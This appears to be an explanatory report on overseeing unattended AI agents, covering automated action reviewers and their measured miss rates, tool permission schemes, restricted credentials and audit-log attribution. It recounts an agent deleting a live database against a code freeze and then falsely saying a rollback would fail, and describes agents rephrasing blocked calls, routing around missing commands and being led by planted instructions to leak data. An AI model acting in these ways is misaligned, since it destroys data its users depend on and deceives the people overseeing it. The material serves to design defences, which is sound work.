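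Claude Code also denies the action when it can't interpret the classifier's answer, or when a separate safety filter rejects the request to the classifier because of something earlier in the conversation. In the second case, it tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that it should continue with other work.

After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total, an interactive session can go back to prompting the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it described ending a scripted run at that point because the run can't go back to prompting, but the agent now keeps working. Stopping gives a persistent agent fewer chances to find a way around the block, but continuing lets Dana's agent check the other machines.

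### Reviewers in other products

Anthropic says that under the `auto` policy in Claude Managed Agents, the server runs calls it classifies as safe and denies those it classifies as high-risk, and the developer's program can't override a denial. If the server's review is inconclusive, the session pauses for a person. This suits an unattended run better than a forced yes or no, because Dana can settle the doubtful calls in the morning.

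The server treats every user message the program sends as the developer's intent. If the program sends a customer's email as a user message, the customer's words can get a tool call approved. Anthropic advises developers to require a person's approval for tools that customers shouldn't control.

In OpenAI's Auto-review, a second Codex agent reviews requests to leave the Codex sandbox. It receives tool outputs as well as messages and tool calls. It can also run read-only checks, so it could look up the dates of Dana's backups, but it could also read false instructions planted in the logs. Codex aborts the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. If the approval policy is `never`, the reviewer receives no requests.

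Qwen Code's documentation, *Auto Mode*, describes a reviewer built much like Anthropic's. A fast check allows most calls, and a slower one reconsiders those the first would block. As with Anthropic's, ask rules still require a person.

### Published error rates

A reviewer can err by allowing a call it should have stopped or by blocking a harmless one. Anthropic's first figures for auto mode, from March 2026, come from three datasets: 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

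Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two more tests, both from August. The first ran the classifier on 1,053 dangerous commands planted in coding sessions. In the second, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier.

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested it too. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with a clear aim but an unclear target or scale. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had an agent propose calls that its task didn't need. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of the reviewer in Codex, on artificial cases of overstepping and on real requests that users had approved.

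| Test (2026) | Risky calls allowed | Harmless calls blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode, employees' sessions, March | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode, artificial data leaks, March | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not reported |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks, April | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex Auto-review, April | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Auto mode, planted commands, August | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Auto mode, Apollo's attacks after the changes, August | 7% | Not reported |
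| Auto mode, unneeded calls, September | 30%, weighted by harm | 1.3% to 2.5% of 316 |

The 17% miss rate is the Anthropic figure most relevant to Dana, because it comes from real agents that were trying to help. But it rests on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

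Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so their 70.3% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. That rate covers only the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed. Another 93 actions were file edits that skipped review, and counting those, auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. In cleanup tasks it missed 92.9%, partly because agents edited files directly when the expected command wasn't available. Dana's full disk is also a cleanup task with an unclear target. The test dates from April, though, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

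Sharma and colleagues count an unneeded payment 27 times as much as an unneeded read. Four other defences allowed between 8% and 13% on the same scale, but they also blocked more of the calls the tasks were permitted to make. When the researchers put the instruction for a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they tried. That fits its rule about explicit requests, but it also means anyone who can edit a scheduled job's prompt may be able to get a dangerous call approved.

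#### When the command hides its effect

A reviewer that reads only the command can miss what the command does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which usually deletes temporary build files. In one project, the file that defines the command also makes it delete the source code, so whether the command is safe depends on the folder it runs in.

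The researchers built 102 tasks with this kind of hidden harm. With auto mode, 62.7% of them ended in harm, and with no approval step, 71.6% did. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The researchers ran the classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's default classifier might do better.

Their own system, Caper, runs the command in a copy of the workspace without network access, gives the reviewer a short report of what changed, and restores the workspace if the reviewer rejects the command. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper, using the same models, reduced harm in the hidden cases from 62.7% to 6.9%, so the reviewer benefited greatly from better evidence. But a trial run can't undo effects outside the container, so Caper couldn't safely test a deletion on a remote backup service. A trial deletion on the local disk also wouldn't reveal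 that the off-site copy was corrupt.

### What a miss rate means for an unattended run

Suppose Dana's agent proposes ten calls that a careful person would reject, and the reviewer misses each one with probability m, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − m)¹⁰.

| Miss rate | At least one of 10 gets through | Expected number out of 52 |
| --- | --- | --- |
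| 5.7% | 44% | 3 |
| 11% | 69% | 6 |
| 17% | 84% | 9 |
| 70.3% | Almost certain | 37 |

The last column assumes that the agent proposes one such call a week for a year. Nine bad restarts a year might be tolerable, but not nine bad deletions of backups. To keep the chance of one or more misses over that year below 1%, the reviewer would need a miss rate of about 0.02%, far lower than any in the published tests.

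Misses are unlikely to be independent. If the classifier misreads Dana's standing instruction once, it may well misread it every night, so the company could have a year without misses or a long run of them. An agent may also rephrase a blocked call and try again. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried up to three times would succeed 43% of the time.

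These figures depend on how often the agent proposes a dangerous action, which is much harder to measure. If an agent proposes one in five years, a 17% miss rate may be acceptable for many jobs.

### A consistent reviewer or a tired person

The strongest evidence for automated review is the August experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

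This is good evidence that a model can outperform people who click through prompts. But the testers weren't protecting their own work, and they did far worse than people in other studies. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment rejected about three quarters of bad requests when the screen explained the consequences. Dana would be protecting her own company's backups, so with a good description of the request she might do at least as well.

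Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

Anthropic reports that a company it commissioned tested three Claude models in auto mode against planted instructions, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. The automated reviewer may have contributed little to this result, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these attacks, wants more independent confirmation. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that an outside tester later succeeded against auto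 mode in small samples.

At 02:07, however, Dana isn't clicking through prompts. Her company can refuse the deletion or queue it until morning, and either choice prevents a mistaken deletion overnight. Supporters of automated review therefore have to show that acting before morning is worth the extra risk. It may well be for a restart, but it usually isn't for an irreversible deletion.

Critics also point out that the reviewer may share the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, but if that model isn't available, Claude Code can use the same model that runs the session. A model that misjudges which backups count as "old" may misjudge them again as a reviewer. Separating the roles still helps because the reviewer isn't trying to finish the task, but its review is weaker than a second opinion from someone who knows the company.

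### Which gates a reviewer can satisfy

Even a perfect automated reviewer would lack authority that only a person can give. If the company's contract with the hospital requires an administrator to approve every deletion, a deletion approved only by a model breaks the contract. Dana can't solve this by switching on auto mode, because she can't change the contract.

The absent person can delegate decisions that belong to her. If she lets a reviewer decide on restarts, she has given permission in advance, and the reviewer judges whether each restart fits it. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox and its limits stay the same. That is accurate about the settings, but an action that would have waited for a person now runs without one, so whoever turns the feature on should have the authority to allow that.

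| Gate | Can a reviewer release the call? |
| --- | --- |
| A product's default prompt for a local, reversible action | Yes, if the operator has chosen automated review |
| Dana's ask rule for restarts | Yes, once she has replaced the rule |
| Dana's ask rule for deleting backups | No, because a mistake could be permanent |
| Company policy that requires a second person | No |
| A contract or law that requires a human decision | No |

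An automated reviewer can reasonably refuse calls at any of these gates, because a wrongful refusal usually just delays the work, while a wrongful approval may lose the data. Dana's company could have one refuse the clearly bad requests before they reach her morning queue. She would have fewer to read, but she shouldn't assume that the remaining ones are safe. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

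If an automated reviewer releases a call, the log must not record its verdict as human approval. The entry should identify the reviewer, its model and version, and the policy it applied, and leave the human approver field empty. Otherwise, an auditor could think Dana had examined the 02:07 restart.

In Anthropic's Managed Agents, each tool call has a general result of "allow", "ask" or "deny", and most also have a record of the policy that produced it. The result is "allow" whether the server reviewed and allowed the call or the developer had allowed the tool in advance, so a company that copies only the result into its own log can't tell the two apart. A person's decision arrives as a separate confirmation event, but the developer's program sends that event, so the company also needs proof of who made the decision.

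## Which tools should an unattended agent be allowed to use?

Refusal, queueing and automated review all begin after Dana's agent has proposed a tool call. Her company can decide much of what the agent may do before then, when it chooses the tools for the nightly run. The usual rule lets read-only tools run freely and requires a person's approval for write-capable tools.

This suits unattended work because much of the job is reading. At 02:07 the agent can go through the logs, measure the disk, list the backups and check the other machines without anyone's approval. A mistaken read also tends to do little harm. If the agent opens the wrong log file, it wastes some time but leaves the file intact.

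Agenta's *Permissions* describes this rule as the default for new agents on the platform. In its example, a marketing agent reads campaign figures without approval but needs approval to post a report to the team's channel. The operator can instead let all tools run without approval, require approval for all of them, or block them all, and can also set permissions for individual tools. Agenta warns that an approval that takes a second in a chat will stall a run at six in the morning, and advises operators to decide beforehand what an unattended agent may do and what it must never do.

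### How a runtime tells reading from writing

#### Labels on the tool

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and the agent runtime fetches the list and passes on the model's calls. The server can attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool:

| Label | Question it answers | Assumed answer if the label is missing |
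| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

A runtime can allow read-only tools and hold the rest. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) points out that, without labels, a tool that lists contacts looks as risky as one that deletes them. StackOne, which sells ready-made tools for agents, now declares whether each action reads, writes, deletes, searches or executes, and its software derives the MCP labels from those declarations.

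These labels can be wrong because whoever runs the server supplies them. A dishonest operator can label a tool read-only when it deletes files, and an honest developer can make a mistake. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore requires runtimes to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Tools* is part of the current specification, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July.

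A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog recounts how the rule came about. When developers first proposed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a runtime could do with information it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted runtimes to ignore labels from untrusted servers. They settled on calling every label a hint and letting each runtime decide how much weight to give it.

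Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, is closer to Hosmer's view. It advises against basing any decision about tool use on labels from untrusted servers. Ignoring those labels loses few useful warnings, because a tool with no label already counts as destructive.

In practice, most runtimes treat any installed server as one the user trusts. Whoever installs a server for Dana's agent is therefore vouching for its labels, probably without having read them.

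#### Analysis of the command

Labels don't help much with a shell, because a shell can run almost any command. The runtime has to examine the command instead. The coding agent Ferret has a read-only mode that blocks file edits, web access and any shell command on a list that includes `rm`, `mv`, `curl` and `git push`. A blocked call returns an error instead of asking for approval, so an unattended run doesn't hang.

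Lists of forbidden commands have gaps. Ferret's documented list, for example, omits `find`, a program that searches for files but can also delete them. A list of permitted commands is safer, but a permitted command may still do more than its name suggests. Checking a project's Git status can run programs that the project defines, so Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, advises users to pick a shell prompt that can report the status without running them. Anyone who can change the project may be able to change what the status check does, as with the `make clean` command that deleted source code in Wu, Chen and colleagues' example.

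#### Credentials that cannot write

If an agent's credential lacks write permission, the service that holds the data enforces the restriction. For example, if the agent's key can list backups but can't delete them, the backup service will reject a delete request no matter how the tool is labeled or the command is worded.

Ellipsis, a company that runs agents in the cloud, issues each session a GitHub token that expires after an hour. According to Ellipsis' *An isolated computer for every session*, a read-only setting produces a token that can read code, issues and pull requests but not change them. A token can also have different permissions for different parts of a project. In *Sandboxing coding agents*, micahflee recommends one that can change code, issues and pull requests but only read the project's automated jobs.

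The person who issues the credential can defeat this restriction by granting too much access. Zed similarly warns that if the user lets an agent write anywhere in the home directory, its sandbox won't stop the agent from adding an attacker's key to the folder that controls remote logins. Leaving a second credential with broader permissions in a configuration file would also defeat the restriction, because the agent could use that one instead.

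#### Removal of the tool

The model can't successfully call a tool that the runtime doesn't offer. An MCP server can also withhold some tools, since the specification allows the list of tools it returns to depend on the caller's permissions. For example, a runtime that connects with a read-only key might receive only the tools that read data.

Removing a tool works only if no remaining tool can do the same thing. Dana can take away the deletion tool, but an agent with an unrestricted shell can still run `rm`. Agents in Ji and colleagues' tests similarly worked around a missing command.

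| Method | Who can defeat it | A likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | The tool's developer, or whoever runs its server | Trusting every server that somebody installed |
| Command analysis | An agent that writes the command another way, or anyone who can change the project | Leaving a dangerous command off the list |
| Credential that cannot write | Anyone who leaves a stronger key within the agent's reach | Granting more than the job needs |
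| Removal | An agent with another route to the same effect | Leaving a general shell in the run |

For Dana's backups, the restricted credential is the most dependable of these options because it still blocks a deletion that the runtime wrongly allows. Removing the deletion tool as well keeps the agent from wasting rounds on calls that the service will reject.

### Why unknown tools count as write-capable

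When a runtime has no information about a tool, it should treat the tool as write-capable, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. If the tool turns out to be read-only, Dana finds an unnecessary refusal in her report and adds the tool to the list. MCP's default values follow the same principle, although runtimes vary in how strictly they apply them.

A tool's name is poor evidence of what it does. A tool called `get_report` might read a report, or it might create one, store it and email it to the whole department.

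The list can also change during the night. An MCP server may add a tool at 03:00 and notify the runtime before anyone at Dana's company has looked at the tool. Fluidbox, FluidZero's product for running agents in sandboxes, keeps new tools out by locking the list of tools and the arguments each one accepts when a run begins. It can't detect a change in what an existing tool does on somebody else's server, so Dana still needs the restricted credential.

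### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent wiped a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app on Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything, and had told the agent not to make changes without his permission.

According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent ran a destructive database command anyway. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but when he tried one, it worked.

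Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the one behind the live app. He called this unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also said the company was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing the code.

Lemkin's freeze was only text in a conversation and didn't change the agent's permissions, so the agent could still write to the live database. If its credential had worked only on a development copy, the same command would have destroyed test data. Read-only access to the live database would also have prevented the deletion while still letting the agent look up records.

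Even with separate credentials, an agent that can edit and publish the app may reach the live data through it, because the app needs write access to function. Publishing therefore has to require approval too. Separate credentials also would not have corrected the false claim about the rollback, which could have persuaded a less stubborn user to give up on the data.

Lemkin was working with the agent himself, not running a scheduled job. But the agent ran the command without his approval, so he was no more able to stop it than Dana is at 02:07.

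### How three products restrict unattended work

#### PegasusAI Studio

In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of freedom for the agents on their scientific platform. At "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes, which the user carries out. At "approve", the default, the agent acts by itself within the limits described earlier, and never needs approval to read. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

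In one reported case, an agent diagnosed a failed workflow before it needed anyone's approval. The workflow, which reconstructs images of a black hole, had failed twice when the user asked for help. The agent read the logs and found that three of the four software packages the workflow needed were missing. With the user's approval, it rebuilt them, and the third run finished without a failure, less than an hour after the first had failed. Because the diagnosis only involved reading, a team could have an agent diagnose failures automatically at night and leave the repairs for someone to approve in the morning.

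The researchers haven't moved any class of action to autopilot, because they first want evidence that the agent can do it reliably without correction. The platform records what happens after each failed workflow and asks users whether the agent's suggestion helped. They had no answers to analyse when they published.

#### Fluidbox

Fluidbox restricts some runs because of where their input comes from. On GitHub, an outsider can propose changes to a public project from their own copy of it, known as a fork. The proposal could contain instructions meant to mislead an agent that reviews it. Fluidbox makes runs on these proposals read-only from the start, and according to FluidZero's *Security model*, nobody can approve an exception.

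The restriction also holds when no person is available. In autonomous mode, the runtime replaces each "ask" with a fallback answer from the operator's policy and records both the "ask" and the answer. FluidZero explains that even a permissive fallback wouldn't let a run on an outsider's proposal write anything, because the other checks still apply.

Dana's company could use this idea by letting an agent restart a service when the company's own monitoring reports a fault, but giving it read-only access when a customer's email started the run.

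#### Claude Tag

Claude Tag restricts whose access the agent can use. People can connect their own calendars, email and other accounts to Claude, but Anthropic confirms that in a shared Slack channel, Claude uses these personal connectors only for requests their owner made. Scheduled routines and other work that Claude starts by itself in a channel use the channel's access, never anyone's personal connectors. A user can save their permission so that Claude doesn't ask again, but this applies only to tasks for which that user mentions Claude.

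Anthropic's separate cloud service for scheduled tasks doesn't follow this rule. It acts through the user's linked accounts, and users are warned that its actions appear "as you."

If Dana ran her nightly check through a Slack channel, the agent couldn't delete anything from her personal inbox. It could still delete the company's backups if the channel's account had permission, because the rule doesn't distinguish reading from writing. An administrator can also defeat the rule's purpose by connecting the channel with a personal login, which gives every scheduled run that person's access. Anthropic tells administrators to create a dedicated account instead, and warns that everyone in the channel can use anything the account can access.

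### Harmful reads and harmless writes

#### A read that marks a message as seen

Suppose Dana's agent looks through her inbox for disk warnings. If opening a message marks it as seen, an urgent alert may no longer stand out when she wakes up. A tool that does this changes her mailbox, so it shouldn't be labeled read-only.

IMAP, a widely used standard for reading mail on a server, has a form of its fetch command that doesn't mark messages as read, so a tool that uses it can count as read-only. If a service has no such option, the company has to decide whether anyone relies on the read marks, and Dana probably does.

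#### A costly query

An agent with a read-only credential can still run database queries that are expensive or slow the database down for everyone else. If a query costs $5 and the agent repeats it every minute from 02:00 to 08:00, the company pays $1,800 for 360 queries.

The run therefore also needs limits on time and money. Fluidbox checks these limits before anything else, and FluidZero doesn't let an approver waive them. MCP requires servers to limit how often their tools run, which would catch repeated calls but not a single enormous query.

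#### A web request that carries data out

Fetching a web page can send information as well as read it, because the request itself can contain data. If the agent fetches a URL that points to an attacker's site and includes a customer's name, the attacker can read the name in the site's logs.

Claude Tag sends most outgoing web requests through a proxy, which blocks destinations that no setting allows. Administrators can also restrict which HTTP methods, or types of request, the agent can use with a listed site. Permitting only GET, the usual method for fetching a page, would block ordinary uploads, but the address in a GET request can still contain private data. The choice of permitted sites therefore matters more than the choice of methods, and a runtime should treat a fetch from an arbitrary site as sending data to an unknown recipient.

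#### A harmless read followed by a harmless send

Reading customer records and sending email may each be fine alone, but an agent that can do both can leak the records. Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker who controls the untrusted content can trick the model into sending the private data. The Model Context Protocol blog cites a demonstration in which the attack began with the description of a calendar event.

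Labels on individual tools can't prevent this because the risk comes from the whole run. The runtime could track what the agent has read and, once that includes untrusted content, hold any call that could send data out. Dana's logs may contain both customers' details and text that strangers typed into a web form. If so, the runtime would start holding these calls within minutes of the run starting, including the one that sends her morning report.

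A tool that can send the report only to Dana's address is better for that job. Planted instructions can't redirect the report, and the agent doesn't need a general email tool.

#### A draft

A strict split between read and write tools would also hold back writes that somebody can easily discard. Anthropic says that when Claude Tag works on code, the result is usually a draft pull request. Dana can read it in the morning and close it if she doesn't like it, without any change to the live software. Blocking the draft would lose a night's work and add very little safety.

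Opening a draft pull request may still notify colleagues or start automatic tests, and in a public project anyone can read it. The agent's credential may also permit more than drafting. A token like micahflee's, which can change both code and pull requests, could let the agent merge its own pull request unless the project protects its main branch.

### From observation to irreversible change

A better classification also considers who receives the information and whether anyone can undo the effect. One possible scale has five levels:

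| Level | What the call does | Default in an unattended run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Returns information within set limits on cost | Run |
| Draft | Creates something that takes effect only if a person uses it | Run, in a place set aside for drafts |
| Reversible change | Alters a live system in a way that somebody can repair | Refuse, unless an advance rule covers it |
| Disclosure | Sends information to a person or an outside system | Refuse, unless the operator has fixed the recipient and purpose |
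| Irreversible change | Destroys data, spends money or does something else that nobody can reliably undo | Refuse, and save a proposal |

A call that fits two levels should take the stricter one, so fetching a page from an unfamiliar site counts as disclosure. A call the runtime can't classify belongs at the bottom of the table. The operator assigns the levels, because an agent trying to finish its task shouldn't decide how dangerous its own calls are.

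Dana's run then looks like this:

| Step | Level | What happens at night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the logs | Observation | Runs |
| Measure disk space | Observation | Runs |
| List the fourteen backups with dates and sizes | Observation | Runs |
| Check the other machines | Observation | Runs |
| Write the report and the proposed deletion | Draft | Runs, on a disk with free space |
| Send the report to Dana | Disclosure | Runs, because the address is fixed |
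| Pause the backup job | Reversible change | Runs only under an advance rule with a time limit |
| Restart the service | Reversible change | Runs only under an advance rule, once the disk has free space |
| Delete the fourteen backups | Irreversible change | Doesn't run |

The level depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. Pausing the backup job is reversible only if somebody or something resumes it, so the runtime should resume it automatically when the time limit ends. A restart is reversible only if the service keeps nothing important in memory. It would destroy any test results that the service hasn't been able to write to the full disk.

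The company can also make a useful action less dangerous by changing the tool. It could replace the agent's deletion tool with one that moves backups older than ninety days to spare storage. The new tool would accept files from only one folder, copy them to a fixed destination, verify each copy and then remove the original. The program behind the tool would hold the credential needed to remove files, and the agent's own credential still couldn't delete anything.

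Moving the backups is reversible, so Dana could allow it in advance for nights when the disk fills up. The agent could then free disk space and restart the service before morning, and she could decide at 07:30 whether to delete the old files.

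## How can a log keep the requester, the actor and the credential owner apart?

Suppose Dana lets the agent move old backups to spare storage at night. The storage service keeps its own log, which may contain the entry "02:07, dana, move, fourteen files". Dana allowed such moves in advance, but she didn't move these files or ask anyone to move them that night. To correct the entry, her company has to know how her name got there.

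### How a log comes to name the wrong person

A service can identify the sender of a request only by the credential that comes with it. It looks up the account that the credential belongs to and writes that account's name in its log. If the program that moves the backups uses a key from Dana's account, the service records Dana. The entry correctly names the credential owner and is misleading only if somebody reads it as a record of who acted or who asked.

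On GitHub, which hosts software projects, a deploy key gives a machine access to a project without a personal login. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, when a machine uses such a key to upload changes, the "pushed by" field in GitHub's automation service shows the administrator who verified the key. That person may have verified the key years earlier and had nothing to do with the change.

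Anthropic's scheduled cloud tasks, called Claude Code routines, also act under their owner's name. Anthropic says this applies to commits, pull requests, Slack messages and project tickets. It applies no matter who or what starts the run, so if a monitoring tool starts Dana's routine at 02:07, the commit still carries her name. By default, Claude can push only to branches whose names begin with `claude/`, so the branch name is a clue that Claude made the commit, but Dana can switch that restriction off.

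#### Names that come from the schedule

GitHub Actions, the automation service, runs files of automatic steps called workflows and associates each scheduled workflow with an "actor". It would be easy to assume that the actor is whoever last edited the schedule, but GitHub's documentation supports only a narrower rule. It describes two events that change the actor:

- A user changes the project's default branch, which is the version of the code that scheduled workflows run on.
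- A user commits a new schedule to a deactivated workflow, which also reactivates it. In public projects, GitHub deactivates scheduled workflows after 60 days without activity.

Neither event requires the user to know what the workflow does. GitHub sends notifications about a scheduled workflow to whoever last changed its timing, who may not be the listed actor. If Dana set the time in March and a colleague changed the default branch in June, GitHub would notify Dana about the nightly run but list her colleague as its actor.

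Listing the wrong person as the actor can also stop the job. Some companies manage their staff's GitHub accounts through a central identity system. If that system removes the actor's account, the scheduled workflows stop, so Dana's nightly checks could end because the colleague who once changed a branch has left the company. If a person is removed only from the GitHub organisation, the workflows continue, with the former member still listed as the actor.

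#### Names that a service account hides

A company can keep the wrong person's name out of the log by giving the agent its own service account, but the log may then omit the person who made a request. Claude Tag uses this kind of account in shared Slack channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that a channel member without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow it. The repository's log then shows Claude's account. If the code later leaks, an investigator can't tell from the account name which member asked for it.

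Anthropic has two reasons for the separate accounts. Agents now respond to events long after the person who set them up has logged off, and several people may direct an agent at once in a shared channel, so no one person's permissions would always be right. Auth0, which sells identity software, prefers credentials that stay tied to a user's permission, because shared service credentials "erase attribution" (*Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*).

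Each company is right about a different kind of action. When Dana types an order in the afternoon, a log that names only a service account leaves out the person who made the request. At 02:07 nobody has asked for the move, so the service account is the more accurate name. A log with a single name field will be wrong in one of these cases.

### Quoting a person and acting for a person

This problem is older than AI agents. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), Lampson, Abadi and colleagues developed a notation for requests that pass through several machines and programs, so that a server could report a request as coming from "Abadi working through a remote machine" rather than just from Abadi.

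Their notation has four main parts:

- `A says s` means that principal A makes the statement s, which can be a request such as "delete the backups".
- `A ⇒ B` means that A speaks for B. If A says something, we can believe that B says it too.
- `A | B` means A quoting B.
- `B for A` means B acting on behalf of A, after A has delegated the right to do so.

The first and second parts are enough to explain the false entry in the storage log. A key that belongs to Dana's account speaks for Dana, written `Key ⇒ Dana`, so the service treats every request made with the key as Dana's, including the agent's requests.

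#### Quoting

Suppose the agent has its own key and tells the backup service that Dana wants the old backups deleted. The notation for this is:

`Agent | Dana says "delete the backups"`

By definition, it is equivalent to:

`Agent says (Dana says "delete the backups")`

In words, the agent reports that Dana wants the deletion. Lampson and colleagues point out that Dana may not have said so, because whoever quotes her "could be mistaken or lying". A language model can easily misread Dana's instruction to deal with routine faults as a request to delete files, and then report that interpretation as her wish.

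The agent may also repeat a false quotation. If an attacker plants the line "Dana: delete the old backups" in the service's logs, the agent's report becomes:

`Agent | Log | Dana says "delete the backups"`

This is the agent quoting a log that quotes Dana, and nothing in it came from her.

To establish that Dana asked, the company needs a statement that reached its systems from her. In the 1992 theory, only a channel, such as a terminal connection or an encrypted session, can make a statement to a computer directly. A person makes a statement through a channel that speaks for them, such as the session Dana opens with her password.

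A log can follow the same rule. The runtime should name Dana as the requester only if it can point to a request for this action that arrived through her logged-in session. The runtime should fill in the requester field itself, because a model that writes "requested by Dana" is only quoting her.

#### Delegation

Delegation is stronger than quoting because it requires something from Dana. Lampson and colleagues build it in two steps, followed by a deduction:

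1. Dana delegates: `Dana says (Agent | Dana ⇒ Agent for Dana)`. She declares that when the agent quotes her, it may speak as "the agent for Dana".
2. The agent accepts: `Agent | Dana says (Agent | Dana ⇒ Agent for Dana)`. It makes the same declaration while quoting her.
3. One of the theory's axioms is `Dana ∧ (Agent | Dana) ⇒ Agent for Dana`, where ∧ means "and". Dana and the agent quoting her can therefore jointly decide who speaks for "Agent for Dana". Both have now made the declaration, so a server can accept that `Agent | Dana ⇒ Agent for Dana`.

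Dana and the agent must both consent because a request from "Agent for Dana" is supposed to reflect a contribution from each. The delegation covers only statements in which the agent quotes Dana, so the agent doesn't accidentally use her authority for its own requests.

A server can now give three principals different permissions. It might let Dana delete backups, let "Agent for Dana" move them, and let the agent by itself only list them. If the agent used Dana's own key, the server couldn't make these distinctions.

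But the deduction doesn't include any statement from Dana about a particular deletion. She contributes only step 1, which she could have made in March. If "Agent for Dana" asks to delete fourteen files at 02:07, the server can verify that she delegated authority to the agent, but not whether she asked for those files to be deleted.

That is enough for deciding on access. Lampson and colleagues explain that `A says s` means the system can proceed as though A had made the statement, even though A may be absent and may never have seen it. An audit log has to meet a stricter standard, because people use it to find out what actually happened. A log that copies names from the access check can name Dana as the requester when the system only treated the request as hers.

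The paper also limits how long a delegation lasts, suggesting about 30 minutes before the agent has to ask for a renewal. Dana can't renew anything at 02:07. Lampson and colleagues recognised this problem for jobs that continue after the user logs out, and proposed a separate service to renew the credentials on the user's behalf. They hadn't worked out the details and called it "a tricky exercise" in balancing convenience, availability and security.

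### Subject and actor in a token

OAuth is a standard way to give a program limited access to an account, using a token instead of the password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth so that a token can name more than one party. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has approved the extension as RFC 8693.

A program trades one token for another by sending a request to an authorization server. The request must include a subject token, which identifies the party on whose behalf the program is asking. It can also include an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. If the server returns a token that names both, the subject appears in a field, or claim, called `sub` and the actor in one called `act`.

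Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it represents Dana. Under impersonation, a service that receives the token can't tell the agent from Dana. They also mention a third case, in which a principal acts on its own behalf.

| Situation | `sub` | `act` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana calls the service herself | Dana | Absent |
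| The agent impersonates Dana | Dana | Absent |
| The agent acts with authority that Dana delegated | Dana | The agent |
| The agent acts on its own behalf | The agent | Absent |

The first two rows are identical, so a token with only Dana's name doesn't prove that Dana was there. The standard makes the actor token optional and leaves it to the authorization server whether to issue a token with both names, so Dana's company has to configure its server to require the actor.

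Even when a token names both the subject and the actor, it shows authority, not who made the request, as in the 1992 theory. A program can receive a refresh token, which lets it get new tokens when the user isn't present. At 02:07 the agent could therefore present a valid token with Dana as the subject and itself as the actor, based on permission she gave in March. The log needs a separate field for the requester, and the runtime shouldn't copy `sub` into it.

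If Dana's agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, the `act` claim can contain the earlier actor inside the later one. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking such a chain from one exchange to the next. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, similarly finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals that may change or lapse.

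#### The subject when no user exists

A company's systems often pass a request through several internal services. A transaction token is a short-lived, signed token that carries the identity behind the request from one service to the next. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes rules for filling in this token when an agent is involved. This too is an individual's draft without IETF endorsement, and the 22 May version expires on 23 November 2026.

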